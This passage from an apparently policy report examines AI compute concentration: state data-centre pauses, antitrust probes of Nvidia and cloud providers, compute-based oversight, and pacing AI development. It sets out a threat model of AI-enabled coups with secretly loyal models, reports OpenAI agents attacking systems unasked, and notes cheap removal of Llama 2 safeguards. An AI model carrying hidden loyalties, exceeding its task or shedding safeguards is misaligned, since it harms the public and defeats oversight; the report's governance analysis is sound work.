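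Owners can also increase their compute without building anything. If new chips do three times as much work per watt, a company that replaces every chip in a 1 GW site triples its compute within the same power limit. A newcomer without a site can't do this. Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have many sites and can afford the chips, so a long freeze would probably protect them the most.

The companies most exposed to a Texas pause are mostly smaller ones. Bickerton cites a Morgan Stanley analysis that lists the developers MARA, Cipher, SEI and Galaxy Digital, and a Baird study that adds Oracle and CoreWeave. A pause could therefore slow OpenAI and leave it with fewer alternatives to the biggest cloud providers.

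New York's moratorium covers only the largest data centres, so smaller cloud companies can still build. This is a better way to limit concentration than a general freeze, though it wouldn't help a new frontier developer that needs a very large cluster. Removing tax breaks that only large sites can get would be simpler, and it would save states money without blocking anyone.

A pause could also give a state the bargaining power to ask for public access to compute. Hinojosa's published demands cover union labour, secrecy, household bills, water, subsidies and local consent, but not who may use the compute.

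## What competition law can do

Unlike state governments, competition authorities generally can't limit how many data centres companies build, because building more compute is legal however large the builder is. They can act when a company shuts out its rivals or buys a firm those rivals depend on. By December 2026, authorities in the United States, the EU and the UK were looking at chips, cloud services and the main site for sharing open models. Of the inquiries described below, only the US Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia is reported to cover who gets scarce AI chips.

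### Why size alone is legal

A new data centre adds to the supply of compute, which usually lowers prices. US law allows a monopoly won through a better product or better management. To win a monopolization case, an authority has to prove that the company has market power and that it excluded competitors in a way it can't justify by lower costs or better service. Similarly, an EU authority has to prove that a company is dominant and has abused its position.

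Market power would be hard to prove against a cloud owner. US courts rarely find monopoly power when a company's share is below 50%, and EU courts presume dominance only at about 50% or above. Google owns more AI compute than any other company, but only a quarter of the total. Nvidia's market power would be much easier to prove, since it accounts for about 65% of the compute sold by the end of 2025.

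An authority could define a narrower market, such as large blocks of new chips available within a year, if it could show that buyers had no reasonable alternative. It would also have to consider more than the number of AI models on sale because, as Marciniak points out, competing models may all depend on the same cloud or chip supplier.

Buying compute in bulk is also legal. To challenge it, a competition authority would need evidence that a developer had reserved chips to keep them from competitors, for example by leaving them idle. Such evidence would be hard to find while OpenAI and Anthropic are short of capacity.

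### How a company could shut out its rivals

A cloud company that also sells AI models could refuse compute to a competing developer or offer it worse terms, which competition lawyers call foreclosure. Bologa (2026) reports in *AI Antitrust* that Gail Slater, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, worries about a dominant cloud provider favouring its own AI through pricing, bundling or "preferential access to compute". An authority would have to show that the cloud company could harm the developer, that it would gain from doing so, and that competition would suffer.

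Whether the cloud company would gain is partly arithmetic. Cutting off a developer pays if:

d × S × m > L

Here S is the sales the developer would lose, d is the share of those sales that would move to the cloud company's own model, m is the profit margin on them, and L is the profit the cloud company would give up by not renting out the compute.

Suppose a developer pays a cloud company $10 billion a year for compute, of which $3 billion is profit for the cloud company. Without that compute, the developer would lose $20 billion of sales, and the cloud company would keep half of any sales it won as profit. Cutting the developer off would be profitable if more than 30% of the lost sales moved to the cloud company's own model. If the cloud company also owned 14% of the developer, and the developer had the same profit margin on its sales, the cloud company would lose another $1.4 billion and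 the threshold would rise to 44%.

In a shortage, the cloud company could immediately rent the chips to someone else, so L would be close to zero. The threshold would then fall to 14% with the stake and to almost nothing without it. The developer would also have the most trouble finding a replacement during a shortage, so the risk of foreclosure is greatest then.

It may be legal for a company to refuse to rent AI chips to a competitor, even if refusing is profitable. US courts seldom force a company to deal with a competitor. In the EU, an authority usually has to show that the competitor can't do without the supply and that refusing it would eliminate competition. That is hard to show when several large companies rent out AI chips.

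Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take another. An authority has to prove that the products are separate, that the seller has market power over the first, that it pressured customers to take the second, and that this hurt rival sellers of the second. Critics of Nvidia often point to CUDA, the company's programming software, which runs only on Nvidia chips. Developers who have written years of code for CUDA would have to rewrite much of it to use another company's chips. That helps Nvidia keep customers, but a company doesn't break the law just by making software for its own hardware.

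Exclusive supply deals become unlawful when they cover so much of a market, for so long, that rivals can't grow large enough to compete. US courts have usually looked for about 40% of the market or more. Nvidia's deal at PORTS-Pike reserves the first 4.25 GW for its own systems. Even if all of it opened in one year, it would be about 11% of the 38 GW that companies expect to open in 2027, so an authority would need to find many similar deals to reach 40%.

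Purchases of small but important firms are easier to stop, because an authority can act on a prediction of harm. In the United States, it has to show that a deal may substantially lessen competition. If the buyer and the target don't compete with each other, the authority needs evidence that the buyer could use the target to harm rivals and would gain from doing so.

Switching costs aren't unlawful by themselves. A business that has trained its staff on one cloud and built on its special features will find it expensive to leave, even if the cloud company has done nothing wrong. The EU and the UK therefore have newer laws that let authorities set rules for a powerful company without first proving an offence. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) noted when it opened a case against Microsoft under such a law that designation "does not assume wrongdoing" (CMA, 2026).

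### Nvidia's deals and the Arm inquiry

Nvidia announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open AI models and data. It will pay shareholders $11.9 billion and set aside up to $1 billion in shares for employees who stay, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). The site hosts more than three million models, and over 18 million developers use it. The payment to shareholders is about 80 times Hugging Face's annual revenue of $150 million, so Nvidia is probably paying mostly for future growth and the site's position in the industry.

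Justice Department officials are asking whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it against competitors, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. As of 29 October, the department had not publicly challenged the deal or announced a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review.

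Nvidia could harm rivals through Hugging Face by making models easier to run on its own chips than on AMD's or Google's. It might also learn early about developers' choices of models and hardware. But it couldn't take back models people have already downloaded, and developers can post their weights elsewhere.

Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and to support other companies' chips and clouds. A competition authority could make this promise a binding condition of the deal, but someone would then have to judge whether late support for an AMD chip was discrimination or an ordinary delay.

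The department's wider investigation of Nvidia, which began under President Biden, matters more for access to compute. According to 鲍, in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered larger chip allocations to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up. When chips are scarce, a larger allocation can be worth more than a discount, so such offers could have much the same effect as refusing to sell the chips separately. Nvidia could reply that chips and networks work better when it designs them together. As 鲍 notes, an investigation isn't evidence of wrongdoing and may not lead to a lawsuit.

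The Groq deal also illustrates a way around merger review. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its top executives in a $20 billion deal, rather than buying the company. Stan reports that the department is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a review. Microsoft, Amazon and Google made similar deals with smaller AI developers in 2024, so a finding against Nvidia could affect how large companies absorb start-ups.

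The FTC is reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses designs for central processors and now competes with some of its customers in data-centre chips. These processors work alongside AI chips in servers, as in Nvidia's GB300, which combines Nvidia's AI chips with a processor based on Arm's designs. The FTC would have to show that Arm used its control of the designs to weaken competing chip makers, perhaps by delaying licences or raising fees. As of 1 December, Bologa described the inquiry only as reported.

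### Deals too small for the EU to review

The European Commission normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of annual sales in the EU. A second test lowers this to €100 million but adds other conditions. Nvidia easily exceeds both amounts, but Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is too small for the first test, and it would meet the second only if most of its sales were in the EU.

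Sales are a poor measure of a young technology company's importance. A firm that gives its product away may have little revenue but millions of users, and a buyer may want it for those users. Germany and Austria also consider the purchase price when deciding which mergers qualify for review, so a $12.9 billion deal could qualify in either country if the target does enough business there.

Some national authorities can call in smaller deals and pass them to the Commission. Italy did this in 2024 when Nvidia was buying Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission approved the purchase without conditions, but Nvidia challenged the Commission's right to review it. Bologa reports that an EU court will rule in December 2026 (on 16 December, according to a link in the article).

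If Nvidia wins, the Commission will find it harder to review deals like the purchase of Hugging Face. It could still examine how Nvidia behaves after such a deal. Under a 2023 judgment of the EU's highest court, national authorities can also treat a dominant company's purchase as an abuse of its position, even if the deal was too small for merger review.

If the Commission wins, a country with powers like Italy's could refer the Hugging Face deal to it. Ten civil society organisations have asked European authorities to investigate. They fear that Nvidia would steer Europe's open-source AI toward its own products, making European developers more dependent on its chips even as they relied less on foreign models.

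### The cloud cases in the EU and the UK

On 8 December 2026 the EU brought cloud services under its Digital Markets Act (DMA) for the first time, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The DMA imposes duties on "gatekeepers", companies whose services many businesses need to reach their customers. Amazon and Microsoft have six months to bring Amazon Web Services and Azure into compliance, and fines for failing to comply can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

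A service normally falls under the DMA if it has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU, and its owner is large enough. AWS and Azure didn't meet the thresholds. Cloud companies sell mostly through contracts with businesses, which makes individual users hard to count (Kirkwood, 2026, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*). The Commission therefore had to argue from the companies' market position.

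In June, the European Commission gave its preliminary reasons in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026). It found that both companies seemed to benefit from high switching costs, and that their AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor in cloud procurement". AI was increasing demand for cloud services, and much of the increase appeared to go to AWS and Azure.

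*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft complains the Commission left out Google. Microsoft's complaint is stronger for AI than for cloud services in general, because Google owns the most AI compute but has only about 14% of the world cloud market, compared with 28% for AWS and 21% for Azure.

Kirkwood expects two duties to apply directly to cloud services: gatekeepers must let users switch between software offered through their service and move their data continuously and in real time. Few of the other duties were designed for cloud services, but a general one could still help AI developers such as Anthropic by stopping gatekeepers from using their business customers' private data to compete with them.

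The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found competition problems in cloud services but did not order remedies. Its investigation began in October 2023 and ended in July 2025 with a recommendation to consider designating AWS and Microsoft under the UK's digital markets law, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2023). The inquiry group could have imposed remedies itself, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. In March 2026 the CMA's board accepted voluntary changes instead. Between the start of the investigation and that decision, the most compute at any single site doubled about four times.

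AWS and Microsoft each have up to 40% of UK cloud spending, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). They agreed to waive the fees for moving data out when a customer switches provider, charge less for moving data between clouds, and connect their data centres directly to each other and to Google's. The Balanced Economy, a non-profit quoted in Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026), argues that such commitments tend to be too general and hard to enforce. In October the CMA said more could be done, and in November it asked cloud developers for evidence on two technical obstacles, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

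The CMA also found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers who use the same software on Azure. This is the clearest official finding that a large cloud owner has used its control over a product to weaken rivals that need it, though the product is software, not chips. Microsoft made no material progress on this issue, which is one reason the CMA opened a separate case on Microsoft's business software. In October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft and must decide by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Microsoft's business software ecosystem*, 2026).

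### Which remedies would help a new developer

Data portability and lower exit fees mainly help ordinary cloud customers. The EU's Data Act will end switching fees in 2027. In the UK, Microsoft also offers free transfers to customers who move only part of their work. A hospital with years of scans in one cloud could save a useful amount when moving them.

Lower fees for moving data between clouds would make little difference to a frontier developer. At $0.05 per gigabyte, roughly the list price for large transfers, it could move 10 million gigabytes for $500,000. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it moves its data. A new developer needs chips and has little data to move, so it would benefit only indirectly, because businesses could more easily bring their data to its model on another cloud.

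A duty to supply compute without discrimination would help a newcomer directly. Cloud companies would have to offer outside developers the same terms and waiting times as their own AI teams and favoured partners. The DMA already requires fair terms of access to app stores, search engines and social networks, but not to cloud services. A third EU investigation is examining whether the DMA's duties suit the cloud, and it could lead to new duties.

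The rule would be hard to write for a shortage, when some customers have to wait. Long commitments give a cloud company more security, so it can be fair to charge less to customers who make them. But if the rule allowed every difference of this kind, large developers would still be served first.

Reserving capacity for small developers would work better. Requiring Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to set aside 2% of the compute they owned at the end of 2025 would provide about 240,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what Anthropic was using. Renting all of it at $2.35 per H100-equivalent per hour would cost $4.9 billion a year. Small developers would no longer have to queue for this capacity, but they would still need investors to fund the rent.

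Separating cloud businesses from model development would be the most far-reaching remedy. Google, for example, might have to split its cloud business from DeepMind. The cloud company would then have no model of its own to favour, and a new developer could share its plans with the cloud company at less risk. But DeepMind would become another very large customer, and the cloud company would still have good reasons to serve its largest customers first. Google might also lose some of the benefit of designing chips and models together.

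A breakup is unlikely under current law. In 2025 a US judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, even after finding that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, the European Commission can consider a breakup only after a company designated as a gatekeeper has repeatedly broken the act's rules.

Limits on cross-shareholding would stop cloud and chip companies from owning large stakes in AI developers. This would reduce conflicts of interest like the one Google has as Anthropic's investor, supplier and competitor. But a simple ban could hurt newcomers most, because they could not raise money from their suppliers as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

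In the example above, owning 14% of a developer made cutting off that developer less profitable for the cloud company, but the stake would also give the company another reason to cut off the developer's competitors. A better limit would target suppliers with stakes in several competing developers, as Microsoft and Nvidia have in OpenAI and Anthropic. It could also restrict the rights that come with a stake, such as exclusivity and early access to a developer's plans, and exempt small investments in new companies.

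### An exemption for slowing down together

In 2026 AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law so that they could slow AI development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A developer can slow down alone without breaking competition law, but it may lose customers to developers that don't. Courts may treat an agreement between competitors to slow down as a cartel, however strong the safety case for it. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the harm they caused.

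In the administration's phrase "moat-digging", a moat is whatever protects a business from competitors. There is good reason for suspicion, because an incumbent could profit if it and its rivals all stopped developing new models. The hypothetical incumbent described earlier made a profit of $5 billion after spending $10 billion on new models. If it and its rivals stopped development for a year and kept their customers, its profit would rise to $15 billion.

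Whether a slowdown agreement among the leading developers would hurt newcomers depends on its terms. Developers outside the agreement could keep working and catch up, and newcomers could get chips more easily if the leaders also bought fewer. The agreement would protect the leaders if it also bound newcomers, or if the leaders kept buying chips during the slowdown.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and argue for structuring safety talks differently. Existing law allows some cooperation. US agencies said in 2014 that companies sharing information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, so developers could probably share many safety findings if they left out prices, customers and release plans. Developers can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would sue.

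Neither route clearly covers an agreement to delay training. Congress could instead set the same limits for every developer, which would remove the need for a private agreement and let newcomers argue their case in public. If it preferred an exemption, it could require government supervision, set an end date and exclude any agreement on prices or chip orders. Regulators can't grant a full exemption by themselves, because state governments and private companies could still sue even if regulators promised not to.

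## Whether concentration makes AI easier to govern

If Congress limited how fast companies may develop AI, someone would have to check that they complied. Checking a few companies with very large data centres is much easier than checking thousands of small ones, and this is the best argument for tolerating concentration. But a company or government that controls those data centres could become too powerful for anyone to restrain.

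### Why regulators are interested in compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) makes the standard case for regulating AI through its hardware. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but data and algorithms are easy to copy, and talent is hard to measure. Compute has four properties that make it easier to regulate. The last column of the table compares each with evidence from earlier sections.

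| Property | How it helps a regulator | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Large training runs need thousands of chips, big buildings and a lot of power | Epoch AI's site-by-site data covered only 26% of world capacity in March 2026 |
| Excludable | A seller can refuse to deliver a chip, but nobody can take back a copied model | Smugglers brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China |
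| Quantifiable | Inspectors can count chips, and cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour | A count doesn't reveal what the chips are doing |
| Made through a concentrated supply chain | TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes | Export limits give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain |

None of these properties requires a few companies to own the data centres. A large site is easy to detect whoever owns it, and the last property is about who makes the chips. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry that would record each advanced chip from the factory onwards, which could work as well with 200 owners as with five. Having fewer owners means fewer companies to inspect and negotiate with, but the case for oversight supports large sites much more than concentrated ownership.

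Regulating compute also works better for the most expensive models than for those slightly behind. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the US government chose in 2023, would take 43,000 H100s about three months at 30% of their peak speed, which is hard to hide. On the same assumptions, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Thresholds also go out of date quickly. Abilene could now complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about four days, and Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing such limits at least once a year.

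### Cloud companies as inspectors

Governments could ask cloud companies to do much of the checking, as they already ask banks to look for money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for these companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records of who uses large amounts of compute, verifying what those customers do, and cutting off customers who break the rules.

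Cloud companies already have much of the information they would need. They know who pays and how many chip-hours each customer uses. They can probably tell training from inference, partly because chips serving users need constant internet traffic while training chips mostly read data stored nearby. But they can't tell what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without seeing its code and data. Heim and colleagues hope further research will let customers prove such things without revealing trade secrets.

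The scheme works best when the cloud company and the developer are independent, but often they aren't. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI mostly use their parent companies' chips, and together accounted for about 52% of the compute that the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025. For that share, the inspector and the developer would be the same company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover internal use too, but a regulator would then need its own inspectors.

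Even an independent cloud company has little incentive to cut off a large customer. SpaceX, for example, depends heavily on Anthropic's payments. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators make these decisions and cloud companies only carry them out.

### What the law requires now

The United States came closest to this scheme with President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to notify the government before very large training runs and share their safety-test results. It also directed the Commerce Department to make cloud companies identify foreign customers and report any that trained highly capable models. The department proposed detailed rules in 2024 but had not finalised them when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

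No general US law appears to have replaced these duties. The 2026 framework for reviewing models before release is voluntary. Some export licences have limited remote access from China to chips, but they bind only the companies that hold them. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers able to train a frontier model.

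Developers themselves have more duties. Under the EU's AI Act, they must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Neither law requires cloud companies to check their customers.

SB 27, a California bill introduced on 8 December 2026, would limit the percentage of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research. It would also make them wait before using a new model to automate that research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year and had trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

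To enforce a cap like this, the state would need reliable records. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how much compute goes to research, safety work and customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to know about all of a developer's chips, because the developer could do forbidden work on any they missed. Concentrated ownership does help here, because a developer that rents from two suppliers is easier to audit than one that rents from a dozen.

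### Who would control the few

A regulator that oversees only five companies depends heavily on them. The companies know what their unreleased models can do, and Heim and colleagues point out that governments often rely on what developers choose to report. The government also needs the companies, since the Pentagon buys AI from four of the leading developers and states compete for their data centres.

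The companies also influence what the rules will be. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that governments and companies work together to slow AI development. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) replied that the industry shouldn't be trusted to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei may be sincere, but his proposal raises the same suspicion as the antitrust exemption, that leading companies are trying to protect themselves from competition.

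Giving the government more control also creates risks. In June 2026, one government order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer worldwide. A government could use the same power against a company whose politics it disliked, or direct a few large sites towards surveillance. Sastry and colleagues, who favour some regulation of compute, warn that central control could help governments suppress dissent and help powerful companies capture their regulators.

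Some enforcement tools would increase this danger. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would stop working unless a regulator periodically renewed a digital licence. These chips would be easier to control even if thousands of people owned them. But whoever controlled the licences could shut down an opponent's compute, and so could a hacker who stole the keys. Sastry and colleagues call the technology highly speculative and would consider it only for extreme risks.

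### How a small group could take power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that advanced AI could let a few people seize power, even in an established democracy. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who seize power illegally need help from many others, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse.
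2. Advanced AI could do much of this work, so the plotters would need fewer willing people.
3. The AI might be loyal to only a few people. A leader could openly order this, or someone inside a developer could train in a secret loyalty that is hard to detect.
4. A small group might also be the only people with access to the most capable AI, which would give them a large advantage in planning, hacking and weapons design.
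5. The group could then use AI-controlled military systems to stage a coup, build its own forces, or weaken elections and courts from within.

Company executives, heads of state and military officials could all do this. Compute matters most for exclusive access, because it determines who can train the best model and how many copies they can run. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, the developer with the most chips could turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one.

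Nobody has exclusive access to frontier AI now. Several American developers are close together in capability, and open-weight models are some months behind. A plot to seize power would also require armies to rely on AI much more than they do today, and the plotters would need AI that reliably obeyed them, which developers can't yet guarantee. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

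Divided ownership provides some protection against an AI company's leaders seizing power. If OpenAI's leaders tried, Oracle could switch off the machines at Abilene. Google's leaders would face fewer such obstacles, because Google owns both its chips and its AI developer. A government could still cut the power to either company's sites, but that would be little help if the government itself were attempting the coup.

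Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend training AI systems to refuse to help with coups, testing them for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the most capable systems. They advise against merging frontier development into one project unless merging is necessary to reduce other risks. Records of compute use could also help, since they might reveal that an executive is secretly using thousands of chips. Some kinds of oversight therefore make a coup harder, as long as no single person controls the overseers.

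### What Anthropic's delay achieved

Companies may need more oversight if competition discourages them from slowing down voluntarily when the risks grow. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement on this problem. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development across all companies.

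Anthropic then unilaterally delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

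*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a much smaller estimate of the effect. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, suggests that the six-week delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The table compares it with the group's estimates for stronger measures, including a cap on research compute from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

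| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated |
| Waiting 60–90 days | About 2 months until AI research is fully automated |
| Limiting research on new capabilities to 15% of compute from January 2027 | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

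These figures are very uncertain, and they come from one group. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reaches broadly similar results, but it uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it isn't an independent check. It estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. The effects are small because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

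The estimate of two or three days is weak evidence that competition makes restraint useless. Anthropic kept doing other research during the delay, and a company with no rivals that postponed one pretraining run but continued its other work might also gain only a few days.

The effect of competition is easier to see if the leading developer stops all its work and the others carry on at the same speed. Then:

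delay in reaching a dangerous capability = the smaller of D and L

If the leading developer pauses alone, it delays the arrival of a new capability by the length of the pause or by its lead over the next developer, whichever is shorter. With a one-month lead, stopping for six weeks delays the capability by one month, and stopping for a year delays it no further. If every American developer stopped, the relevant lead would be theirs over Chinese developers, which Amodei puts at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. A company with no rivals anywhere would delay the capability by the full length of its pause.

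*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese developers might also slow down if American ones did, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable technology to steal. This slowdown would make a national limit more useful than the formula suggests.

The estimate of two to three days also leaves out what Anthropic did with the time. Better security might stop someone from stealing the model, which would be valuable even if no competitor slowed down. Amodei also hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that competitors often adopt a safety practice after losing job candidates to Anthropic over it. He accepts that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

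When several companies compete, one company's restraint makes its own model safer but gives the public little extra time. If only one company built frontier AI, its restraint would protect everyone, but people would have no alternative if it became reckless or wanted power for itself.

### Three ways to arrange control

A few private owners could keep control under public rules, a government or international body could run the main project, or many developers could have enough compute to build powerful models.

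| Arrangement | Safety | Accountability | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few private owners under public rules | Few companies to inspect, but they still race | Regulators and courts can act if they get the companies' information | Wide, on terms the companies set |
| One public or international project | One decision can stop a dangerous run, but nobody else can correct a bad one | Depends on who controls the government or international body | Whatever that body allows |
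| Wide dispersal | Hard to stop the least careful developer | No group dominates, but regulators have many more developers to watch | Widest, especially with open weights |

The strongest objection to wide dispersal is that a single careless developer could harm everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a serious accident. With five developers, the chance of at least one accident is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%. The risk rises with the number of developers unless each becomes much more careful. Removing the safeguards from an open-weight model can also be cheap. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who did it to Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one GPU.

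Supporters of dispersal can reply that it also gives defenders better tools and makes it much harder for one group to gain exclusive access. This is a good argument for letting many people use powerful models and for releasing older ones once defenders have had time to prepare, but a weaker one for giving everyone the compute to train the most dangerous models.

A single public project would end the race between the companies it replaced, and it could slow down without losing ground to them. But it would put the most capable AI in the hands of people who may already control an army. This is close to the situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear most. (A public computing centre for researchers, of the kind discussed earlier, would not carry this risk, because it wouldn't replace the private developers.)

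The best reply is to divide control within the project. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start a large training run only after several parties approved it with digital signatures, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. If the parties were different countries, no single government could use the project alone. But the technology is unproven, and any party with a veto could block useful work. A national project would also still be racing other countries, so dividing control would deliver most of its safety benefit only with an international agreement.

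Under private ownership with public rules, governments could start now with existing companies. The main weakness is that those companies know more than their regulators and can help write weak rules. To address this, Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have, and letting the government block dangerous training runs through an open legal process. Lifland supports both ideas but thinks Anthropic's own steps are far too small. Evaluators would need protection from the companies that host them, preferably by having someone else choose and pay them.

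This looks like the best of the three options for now, because it leaves several developers able to compete and gives a regulator a manageable number to inspect. The rules would have to bind every frontier developer, since voluntary restraint by one gains little time. They would also have to limit the government's discretion, or officials could gain the power that regulation was meant to keep from companies.

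Public rules could also widen access while slowing research. In one example from Larsen and Dean, a developer cuts research on new capabilities from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Customers would have 2.7 times as much compute from the same data centres, but would wait longer for a better model. Enforcement would be imperfect, though Dean and Larsen (2026) argue on the proposal's website that strong auditing could keep errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer under a 15% cap could secretly use 21%, or 40% more than the rules allowed.
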